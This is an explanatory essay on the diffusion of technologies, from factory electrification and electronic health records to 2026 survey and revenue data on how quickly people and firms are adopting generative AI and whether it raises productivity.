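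The researchers began with about three million American patents and picked out two-word phrases that were absent from everyday English before 1970 but appeared in influential patents. They then used Wikipedia to separate technologies, such as "cloud computing", from new problems and management terms, which left 1,286 technologies. They used transcripts of companies' earnings calls, in which executives answer investors' questions, to identify which ones mattered most to business. They then searched online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of the technologies.

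Kalyani and colleagues dated each technology from the year when patents mentioning it began to grow quickly. They measured how unevenly the related jobs were spread across 917 urban areas, with zero meaning that every area had the same share of a technology's jobs as of all jobs. For the technologies that businesses discussed most, the measure averaged 5.58 in the starting year and fell by 0.068 a year, which would take it to zero after 82 years. When they instead tracked changes within each technology over time, using the full list, they got 54 years, the basis of their summary figure of around 50 years.

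Both figures extend a straight line well past the data, which cover only about the first 30 years of a technology's life. The decline showed no clear sign of slowing in those years, but it could slow later. Perfectly even dispersal is also a demanding standard, because some jobs will always cluster. The engineers who design a technology can stay in a few cities even when people use it daily almost everywhere. Once a tool becomes ordinary, employers may also stop mentioning it, which makes its later spread harder to see.

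Just over half of the most important technologies came from Silicon Valley and the cities between Boston and Washington. Places that pioneered a technology kept an advantage in the related jobs that require a degree for an estimated 45 years, compared with 31 years for less skilled jobs. The exact number of years is less reliable than the difference between the two kinds of job. Work that uses a technology spreads much sooner than work that develops it. The share of a technology's jobs that need a degree falls slowly, from about 57% at the start to 50% after 30 years, partly because later versions are more standardised and easier to use.

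### Is diffusion speeding up?

WIPO's *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* reports that steamships took 117 years to achieve global adoption and 4G took two. But these figures are estimates of how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and widespread use comes later. Mobile phones arrived after 14 years by the same measure, yet developing economies still use them at less than half the intensity of rich ones.

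The start dates make some recent technologies look faster than they were. The lag for mobile phones starts in 1973, the year of the first handheld prototype, but the lags for 2G, 3G and 4G start when a company first offered the service to the public. The first commercial mobile network opened in Japan in 1979. Counting from then would cut the lag for mobile phones from 14 years to 8, the same as for 2G and one year longer than for 3G. Most of the apparent improvement between 1973 and 2001 would disappear, and only 4G would be clearly faster. The lag for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype in 1973, but electric cars were common on American roads around 1900. Counting from then would lengthen their lag from 37 years to about 110.

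4G is also arguably an improved version of something people already had. If every improved version counts as a new technology, lags will look short.

Slow and failed technologies are missing too. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their list has no supersonic airliners. Leaving out failures makes every period look more successful, but leaving out technologies that are still spreading affects recent decades most. Suppose inventions had always taken between 10 and 70 years to reach a country, or 40 on average. By 2023, a researcher could see every arrival of an invention from 1850. For an invention from 1990, she could see only the arrivals that took 33 years or less, which would average about 22. For one from 2009, the average would be 12. The average lag would seem to have shrunk by more than two thirds.

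That cannot explain the whole trend. Steelmaking gives a fairer comparison, because each new process did much the same job as the one before. Average lags were 66 years for steel (1855), 48 for the electric furnace (1907) and 14 for the oxygen furnace (1950). Almost every country with a usable estimate for the oxygen furnace had it within 27 years, well before the data end, so late adopters missing from the data are unlikely to account for much of the fall. Lags were also shortening long before computers, and Comin and Hobijn found this trend throughout the two centuries they studied.

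There is also evidence that products have come to spread faster once they arrive. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?* describes a study by Christophe Van den Bulte of 31 electrical products that American households began buying between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the twentieth century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte linked the change to rising incomes, low unemployment, changes in the population and the nature of the products. Some of these causes could reverse in a long recession.

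The speed of adoption has changed much less for farm seeds. Hybrid corn went from 0.1% of American corn land in 1933 to about 70% in 1946, according to *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn*. Around the turn of this century, genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to reach 80% of American cotton land. It reached the same share in South Africa in five years, which WIPO attributes partly to quicker approval. Both seeds spread quickly because farmers could plant them with equipment they already had. But a genetically modified crop first takes an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval, a stage that hybrid corn did not face.

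The fastest recent examples all relied on existing networks. 4G companies could use many of the masts and shops of earlier mobile networks and sell to many of the same customers. ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its release in November 2022 because it needed no infrastructure beyond the existing internet. That speed depended on decades of earlier spending on cables, phones and computers, and people without a connection could not use ChatGPT.

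Technologies that need their own infrastructure still spread slowly. Solar panels took more than half a century to supply a noticeable share of electricity, and nuclear power took nearly 20 years to reach 1% of the market even in France. Electric cars need chargers. A hospital that buys new software may have to change how its staff work before it sees any benefit, much as factories had to rearrange their machines around electric motors.

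## Why organisations take years to use a new technology well

An organisation usually gains much more from a new machine or program if it also changes how people do their jobs, and sometimes the building they work in, but this takes longer and costs more than buying the technology alone. Economists call the extra spending on training, redesign and new equipment *complementary investment*. When American factories switched from steam to electricity, many bought motors decades before they reorganised around them, so historians can compare the effects of the two steps.

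### Electric motors on the old shafts

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, with leather belts running down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

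Electricity changed little of this at first. In 1895 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, that had begun to take electric power from a dam upriver. The owners had put motors in the basement near the old steam engines and connected them to the same shafts, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

David (1990) told this story in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to economists who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. His account starts in 1881 with the first central generating stations in New York and London. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. David and Wright (2003) put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. The productivity figures in the table are Devine's, with 1879 set at 100.

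| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Until the 1920s, most factories that went beyond the Taftville arrangement used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Then more of them adopted "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Factories could arrange these machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through. Buildings could be lighter and on one floor because the ceilings no longer carried heavy shafts, and staff could alter one department without stopping the others.

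David and Wright explain the delay mainly by the cost of abandoning factories that still worked. Suppose an old steam mill makes cloth for $100 a bale in wages and fuel. A new electric mill would need only $80, but any new mill adds $30 a bale to pay for the building and machines. A company that needs another mill will build an electric one, because its cloth will cost $110 a bale instead of the $130 it would cost from a new steam mill. A company that already owns a steam mill will keep it, because $100 is less than $110. Electricity therefore spreads as old mills wear out or as the industry grows. The price of purchased electricity also contributed to the delay, because it fell sharply only after about 1914, when large regional power companies took over from small local ones.

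### What historians dispute

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, doubt that factories reorganised so slowly. They compared industries in large American cities between 1890 and 1940 by how much power each industry needed and whether a hydroelectric plant was within 70 km. Near the plants, productivity in industries that needed a lot of power was already growing faster by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries had more machinery per worker and a wider range of occupations. When they ignored location and compared industries nationally, they found the same long delay as David. They conclude that factories adapted quickly once they had cheap power, but few had it early on.

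Damron's *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025) followed individual cotton mills in North Carolina, and its results support parts of both accounts. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that switched raised their output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. Mills that ran entirely on electricity did much better than those that kept some steam or water power, as David would expect, though the all-electric mills may have differed in other ways. In other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity, which fits the argument about cheap power.

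Electricity was also only part of the reason for the boom of the 1920s. After the United States cut off mass immigration from Europe, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and David and Wright think this pushed employers to use workers more efficiently. Damron reports that David and others credit electrification with a quarter to a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer estimate in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019) that American productivity grew more slowly between 1899 and 1941 than economists had thought, and that many industries contributed.

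The dispute matters for AI because *AI as Normal Technology* uses factory electrification as an analogy. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, so if expensive power was the main reason factories electrified slowly, AI should spread through organisations faster than electricity did. The analogy is stronger if the main reason was the time it took to replace old plants and habits.

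### The productivity J-curve

Steam, electricity and computers are *general-purpose technologies*, which most of the economy uses and which prompt further inventions. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that such technologies cause statistics to understate productivity at first and overstate it later. Companies begin by spending a lot on training and new ways of working. Accountants mostly treat this spending as an ordinary running cost, so companies seem to be producing less with the same staff. Later the new methods raise output, and the statistics exaggerate the improvement because nobody recorded those methods as an asset. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

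Suppose a company has 100 workers, who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work and train their colleagues instead of making goods. In the third year they go back to production, and the new methods add $600,000 a year to output.

| Year | Goods produced | Unrecorded investment in new methods | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the investment |
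|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $10.6 million | none | $106,000 | $106,000 |

Productivity stayed level and then rose by 6%, although the official figures show it falling by 10% and then jumping by 18%. Even the 6% overstates the technology's contribution, because the company put $2 million of work into the new methods. If it could have earned 15% a year on another investment, $300,000 of the extra output is an ordinary return on that money, and the technology accounts for the other $300,000, or 3%. The company needs three years and four months of extra output to recover its $2 million, so it doesn't break even until more than five years after it started.

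Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the unrecorded investment from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than a dollar for each dollar of computer equipment it owns, they attribute the difference mostly to training and redesign that its accounts leave out. In the journal version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they calculate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level when they included the unrecorded investment in computers and software. The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly, and it would count a stock-market bubble, or profits from a lack of competition, as investment.

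### AI in factories and firms

A fall in productivity can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to American manufacturers after they began using AI, based on two government surveys that asked them about AI in 2017 and 2021. At that time, AI in factories mostly meant systems that inspected products, scheduled production or forecast sales.

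Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. After allowing for differences in size, equipment and management, a plant one standard deviation above the average in AI use was 1.33% less productive. A second method, which compared plants whose managers said a lack of AI expertise was holding them back with other plants, gave a loss of 44%. McElheran and colleagues say the larger figure applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise. The estimate would be wrong if managers who knew about AI differed in other ways that affected output.

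The survey data show some of the disruption behind the losses. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and McElheran and colleagues trace about half of their loss to abandoning management routines that had worked, such as setting production targets and reviewing problems with staff.

Early users that survived tended to grow faster afterwards. Between 2017 and 2021, younger plants that used more AI had about 2% more growth in output per worker. Firms that used more AI also added jobs while manufacturing as a whole lost them. These comparisons leave out plants that closed, so they overstate the gains an adopter could have expected at the start. The researchers also don't know exactly when each plant began using AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasted.

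Evidence from other kinds of firm is more positive, but the gains are still modest. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, summarises a study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024, which found that AI raised output per worker by 4% on average. Each additional percentage point spent on training added 5.9 points to the gain. This suggests that investment alongside AI matters a great deal, although firms that train more may also be better run. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Imas thinks AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, are too recent to show up in these figures.

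### The gates inside an organisation

Software may not need a regulator's licence, but large organisations have their own approval steps. An insurance company that wants a program to draft replies to customers' claims, for example, would have to take it through those steps first.

The company's lawyers check what the supplier may do with customers' data and who pays if a reply is wrong. In Europe, they may have to assess the privacy risks in writing before the program is used. Security staff ask where the supplier stores the data and who can see it. They also test whether a customer could write a letter that tricks the program into revealing someone else's records. If the supplier replaces the underlying AI model a few months later, the staff may need to repeat the tests.

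The procurement department then compares suppliers and negotiates a price. Under European Union rules, public bodies awarding large contracts must generally give suppliers at least 30 days to bid in an open competition, then wait at least ten days before signing so that losing bidders can object. Writing the requirements and scoring the bids take additional time.

Many organisations set their budgets once a year. If requests arrive evenly through the year, the average one waits six months for the next budget. American federal agencies start preparing their budgets about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. An employee with a free account or a cheap subscription doesn't have to wait for a budget, which is one reason individuals often start using AI before their employers do.

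Training comes next, and managers also have to decide who is responsible for the replies. Previously, the clerk who wrote a letter was responsible for it. Now a clerk might approve a hundred drafts a day. The company saves little if she checks each one as carefully as she would have written it, but if she skims them, mistakes go out in the company's name, and she may reasonably object to taking the blame. Settling this can mean changing job descriptions and targets, and in some countries negotiating with employees' representatives.

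Suppose the legal review takes 6 weeks, the security review 8, procurement 12, the wait for a budget 26 and training 8. Done one after another, these steps take 60 weeks. If the reviews and procurement took place during the wait for the budget, the total would be 34. As with overlapping clinical trials, the risk is that this work is wasted if the request fails. The reviews can also uncover a reason to stop, while people seldom learn anything from waiting for the budget.

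Cost or the lack of a good use for a technology holds some organisations back more than regulation or standards do. When McElheran and colleagues looked at what held AI back in factories, 43% of managers named cost, 28% could not identify a good use for it and 12% lacked expertise. Only about 1% blamed uncertainty about regulations or industry standards.

### Electronic health records

American hospitals were slow to adopt electronic health records even though the technology was decades old. In 2008 about 9% of them had even a basic system. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to use electronic records from 2011 and, from 2015, cut Medicare payments to those that did not. The incentive payments came to more than $35 billion. By 2015, 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system.

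Most of that rise seems to be due to the subsidy. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the law and 14.2 points a year after it. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

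Using the records well took longer. In 2015 only about a quarter of hospitals could find, send and receive patients' records electronically and add outside records to their own system. The share reached 70% in 2023, fourteen years after the law. The change also took up doctors' time. A 2016 observational study of 57 American doctors found that they spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

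Patients' survival followed something like a J-curve. Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein studied deaths among Medicare patients at more than 3,000 hospitals from 2008 to 2013. A hospital's death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher for each function, such as electronic prescribing, that its system had at the start. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year per function, so the disadvantage disappeared in a little over a year. Hospitals chose their own systems, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

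### The football makers of Sialkot

The HITECH Act paid hospitals, but their doctors had to do much of the extra work. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) found in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* that a similar mismatch between who benefits and who does the work could almost entirely stop firms adopting a technology in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes many of the world's footballs.

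A traditional football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die, like a pastry cutter. Researchers designed a die that fitted the pentagons more closely together, so each sheet yielded more of them. The new die reduced costs by only about 1%, but manufacturers' profit margins were typically around 8%. The researchers gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms, and after 15 months five were using it.

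Most firms paid cutters a fixed amount per panel. The new die saved leather but slowed cutters down at first, so they would have earned less while the owners kept the savings. A cutter who earned $6 a day and worked a tenth slower would lose 60 cents a day. Owners asked these same cutters whether the die worked, and Atkin and colleagues found signs that some cutters misled them.

Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second experiment among the firms that had received the die. In some of them, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the new method. Significantly more of these firms then adopted it. The payment was small compared with what a firm stood to save. According to J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, the researchers also found no clear link between the slow uptake and a firm's size,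 the ability of its staff or the quality of its footballs.

The experiment involved only a few dozen firms in one city. The payment also did two things at once, compensating the workers and making them demonstrate the die in front of the owner, and both could matter elsewhere. A law firm that bills by the hour loses income if AI cuts a ten-hour job to four, unless it changes how it charges. An employee who finds a way to do a day's work in a morning may be given twice as much work or lose the job, so they have good reason to keep quiet.

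### New firms instead of old ones

A new company has no old factory, pay scheme or habits to change, so it can take customers from established rivals by using a technology better than they do. Offsetting Behaviour's blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) argues that even if most firms are slow to adopt AI, tiny ones that use it well could quickly win a large share of the market. McElheran and colleagues' finding that AI hurt younger plants less than older ones supports this argument. The post gives no evidence on how long this shift would take.

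In past cases, companies using a new technology usually took more than a decade to displace established ones. The steel company Nucor opened its first "minimill", a small plant that melts scrap in an electric furnace, in 1969. Electric furnaces made about 15% of American steel in 1970, 47% in 2000 and around 70% by the early 2020s. Bethlehem Steel, one of the largest companies using the older method, went bankrupt in 2001, though pension costs and imports also hurt it. Amazon sold its first book in 1995, and the bookshop chain Borders closed in 2011. Netflix began renting out DVDs by post in 1998, and the video-rental chain Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010.

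These are famous cases in which a newcomer won, so they probably make displacement look faster and more common than it is. Around half of new American firms close within five years. Online shopping grew more slowly than Amazon's story suggests, from about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to 16% in 2024, and part of that growth came from old chains such as Walmart learning to sell online. Newcomers moved faster when they had less to build. Netflix could start with a website and a stock of discs, while a steelmaker needed a mill. A company that sells work done by AI can rent its computers, so it might grow faster still.

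Displacement can raise productivity a great deal. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth in output per worker in American shops during the 1990s came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to large chains that already existed, so an old company can sometimes benefit from displacement too, by opening a new site instead of reforming an old one.

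Hospitals, schools and government offices face much less pressure from competitors. In most American states, a company needs the state's permission to build certain kinds of health facility, and established hospitals can argue that the area doesn't need another. A tax office has no competitors, so its own staff have to make the change.

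## How fast AI itself is spreading

In the spring of 2026, about 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request. About 20% of American firms said they used AI of any kind, and generative AI helped with about 6% of working hours. By August, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI companies, had passed a rate of $100 billion a year. These numbers measure different things, although people quote each of them as the speed of AI adoption.

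### People and hours

The 62% figure, for May 2026, appears in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. It comes from a quarterly online survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, trace the share from 45% in mid-2024, with a rise in every quarter since. (Their first estimate for that summer was the 40% quoted earlier.)

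Other surveys have found different rates of use. In February 2026, 51% of adults told Pew they did not use chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Pew includes people over 65 and leaves out tools that are not chatbots, so it makes sense that it found less use. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found more, with 65% of adults using an AI platform in a single week in May. That was up from 52% in February, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026). With about 1,000 people in each round, chance alone would not produce a 13-point jump, but the quarterly survey rose by only four points over roughly the same period. SSRS reports on seven platforms by name, including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and those names may remind people of tools built into software they already had.

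Daily use is much less common. Stanford's monitor reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of working-age adults, use it every day. Pew found 24% using chatbots daily, including 4% "almost constantly".

The share of working hours that AI assists with is the best measure of how intensively people use it at work. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of workers in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and it assisted with 6.3% of all working hours, up from 4.1% in 2024. If those users work the same average hours as everyone else, AI assisted with about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

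Those hours are spread thinly across many kinds of work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes a survey in which nearly 14,000 workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked those where they regularly used AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used it. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the people who do them. People who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks, so some of the light use may be due to inexperience.

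### Firms

The U.S. Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 19.8% for the period ending 3 May, and at 37% among firms with 250 or more employees. By July the national share was 21.7%, according to a WeWork analysis described in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026). Other recent American estimates are far higher.

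| Who answers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once | AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Workers | generative AI for their own job | 43% |
| Finance chiefs of about 750 firms | investment in AI | 58% |
| Executives of about 1,000 firms, weighted by employees | any of several AI technologies | 78% |

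Firm size explains much of the difference between these estimates. About 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees, and they account for about 20% of jobs, according to the economist John Haltiwanger in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). Suppose 16% of these small firms and 36% of the larger ones use AI. Counting each firm once gives 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 36%, or 18%. Counting each job once gives 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 36%, or 32%. These results match the first two figures in the table, which come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. When Haltiwanger and his colleagues gave more weight to larger firms in AI-intensive sectors, they got between 50% and 70%, close to what the executives had reported.

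The wording of the question matters almost as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. When it asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the figure rose at once to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). European statisticians ask firms about a list of eight technologies. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used at least one of them in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, and the share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. For production alone, the European share was about 4%, compared with 7% in the United States.

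Just as the question changed, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that business demand had stopped growing, because the employment-weighted share had fallen to 11% under the old wording. The Census figures have since risen again slowly, and up to May all the growth was among firms with 20 or more employees.

A firm that has adopted AI may still use very little of it. Among American adopters, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Chen and Stratton studied 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that had bought AI coding tools, and found that only about half had started using them eighteen months after the purchase (described in Imas 2026, *Who Uses AI (and How)?*).

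### Money

Spending has grown much faster than the number of users. OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, nearly three times what it was a year earlier, and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. Over the first half of the year, the share of working-age Americans using generative AI rose by about six percentage points.

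The two trends can coexist because revenue depends on how much customers use AI rather than how many customers there are. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). A software company that runs AI agents all day can spend more than thousands of people who ask a chatbot for recipes. Sales are also worldwide, while most of the surveys cover one country.

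Adding the two companies' revenues together is slightly misleading. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud marketplace and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic may record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Run rates can mislead too, since they project the latest month's revenue over a full year. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), but its revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

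### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

Three years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, about 20% of American adults used a computer. Three years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995, about 30% were online. By the summer of 2025, a little under three years after ChatGPT's release, 54.5% used generative AI.

The gap is smaller at work. About 25% of American workers used a computer in 1984 and 37% in 1989, while 45% used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes the two technologies as spreading equally fast, but AI is somewhat ahead in the newest figures.

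Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT's spread with that of earlier household products. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and telephones about six, but later products spread faster. Extended to 2022, that trend implies a new product would take about eight years to reach 10% of people and ten and a half to reach 30%. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later. The trend includes only products that eventually reached 70% of homes, so it probably overstates how fast older products typically spread.

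ChatGPT was free to try and ran on devices people already had, which the comparison doesn't take into account. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565, more than $5,000 in today's money, and early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. Someone who spent that much on a computer had presumably decided it was worth using, but someone who tries a free chatbot a few times also counts as an adopter. In April 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it.

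Small businesses also use AI more widely than deeply. In August 2026, 86% of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small-business owners used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Nearly three quarters of users spent nothing or less than $100 a month on it. Owners who sign up for business training are not typical, and the Census Bureau finds that fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees use AI.

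### Why Americans use it more than Europeans

AI adoption differs among rich countries even though the main chatbots cost about the same everywhere and have free versions, so access is not all that matters. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They questioned about 5,000 people per country in May and June 2025 and another 3,000 in January and February 2026, recruiting from online panels and weighting the answers to match each workforce.

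In the second round, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries, which ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The gap in hours was wider. AI assisted with 5.2% of American working hours, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy. The differences are also growing, because adoption barely moved in the three countries with the lowest rates.

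Part of the gap comes from the kinds of jobs people have. The researchers estimated how likely an American worker is to use AI, given their age, sex, education, occupation, industry and size of workplace. They then applied those estimates to the mix of workers in each European country. Differences in the mix accounted for 6.1 points of the average 10.9-point gap. Occupation, industry and firm size mattered about twice as much as age, sex and education.

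Whether the employer encouraged staff to use AI accounted for nearly all of the rest. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if not. Among those given tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used it. Training made no difference once the researchers allowed for the other two factors. Firms that reward good performance and deal with poor performance were more likely to encourage AI. This is similar to an older finding that American firms got more out of computers partly because of how they managed people.

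Encouragement from managers might not close the gap. Managers are more likely to encourage AI where it is obviously useful. The same workers also reported both the encouragement and their own use, and someone who uses AI every day has more reason to notice that the company approves. Bick and colleagues call the evidence correlational, and a trial in which firms encouraged randomly chosen teams would be a much better test.

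### Is it showing up in productivity?

Bick and colleagues also asked AI users how many extra hours they would have needed in the past week without it. Americans who had used AI that week saved 6.1% of their working time on average. Across all American workers, including non-users, the average saving was 2.3%, compared with 1.0% to 1.8% in the European countries.

The FRED Blog estimates that AI saved American workers 2.2% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in 2024. If workers turned every saved hour into output, the increase would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. American output per hour has lately been growing by roughly 2% a year, so AI's share would be noticeable but modest. It would be smaller if people used some of the saved time to finish early. The estimates also rely on workers' guesses about how long their work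 would have taken without AI.

Industry statistics suggest a much larger effect. In American industries where 10 percentage points more workers used AI, output per worker grew by an extra 2.9 points between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, relative to the industry's trend before the pandemic. Across 29 European countries, 10 points more adoption by firms was associated with an extra 2 to 5 points of growth between 2022 and 2024. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and growth from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, which is evidence against the simplest objection, that the industries adopting AI had always grown faster.

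They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and the size of the effect is a good reason to doubt that it did. If each user saves 6.1% of their time, 10 points higher adoption should add about 0.6 points to output, a fifth of the 2.9 found. Applied to the whole country, the industry estimate would mean that 43% adoption had added more than 12 points to American productivity since 2022, but total growth over that period was less than 10%. AI may have benefits besides saving time, but most of the link probably reflects something else that the heavy users have in common, such as investment in other software.

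Executives report the smallest productivity gains. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that executives in the four-country survey mentioned earlier estimated, on average, that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% over three years. Most firms in the survey reported no effect on productivity. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years. These figures would fit either the early stage of a productivity J-curve or a technology that never raises productivity much, and three years of data aren't enough to tell which.

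### Writing the notes and making the diagnosis

Most of the uses described so far require at most an employer's permission. People use AI less than its abilities would suggest in work where privacy rules apply and errors can be serious. According to the St. Louis Fed, researchers had predicted from the content of the work that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do.

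AI note-taking is an exception to the slow spread of AI in hospitals. The software listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical record. In October 2023 the Permanente Medical Group in Northern California made it available to 10,000 doctors and other staff. Over the next 63 weeks, 7,260 of its doctors used it in about 2.6 million visits. By mid-2025, nearly two thirds of American hospitals using Epic's records system had some version of the technology. Electronic records took decades and a large federal subsidy to spread as far.

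The note-takers spread quickly because they needed almost no outside approval. Under American law, software that handles administrative records is not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. A hospital can pay for it from its own budget without waiting for an insurer to cover it. The doctor reads and signs the note and remains responsible for it. Fuller notes can also support higher bills, which gives hospitals another reason to buy the software.

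The tools save little time. Permanente estimated a total saving of 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds a visit. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at UCLA, one of two products cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with usual practice, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the tools in only about three visits in ten. Many doctors say the main benefit is being able to look at the patient instead of the screen.

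Regulatory authorisation is only one of the steps a diagnostic AI program has to pass. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI allowed to diagnose a disease without a doctor interpreting the result. It checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and its maker had tested it on 900 people at ten primary care clinics. A billing code followed in 2021, almost three years later. The company also agreed to accept liability for the program's mistakes, since family doctors who cannot read retinal photographs themselves would be reluctant to take responsibility for its diagnoses.

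Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford looked for AI devices in a database of 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023. They found about 15,000 claims for AI eye examinations for diabetics, of whom the country has some 38 million. Only one other use, a program that assesses the heart's arteries from scans, had more than 10,000 claims. By then the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices, most of them for radiology. Claims miss devices that hospitals use without billing separately, so real use was higher, but FDA authorisation clearly did not lead to use on many patients.

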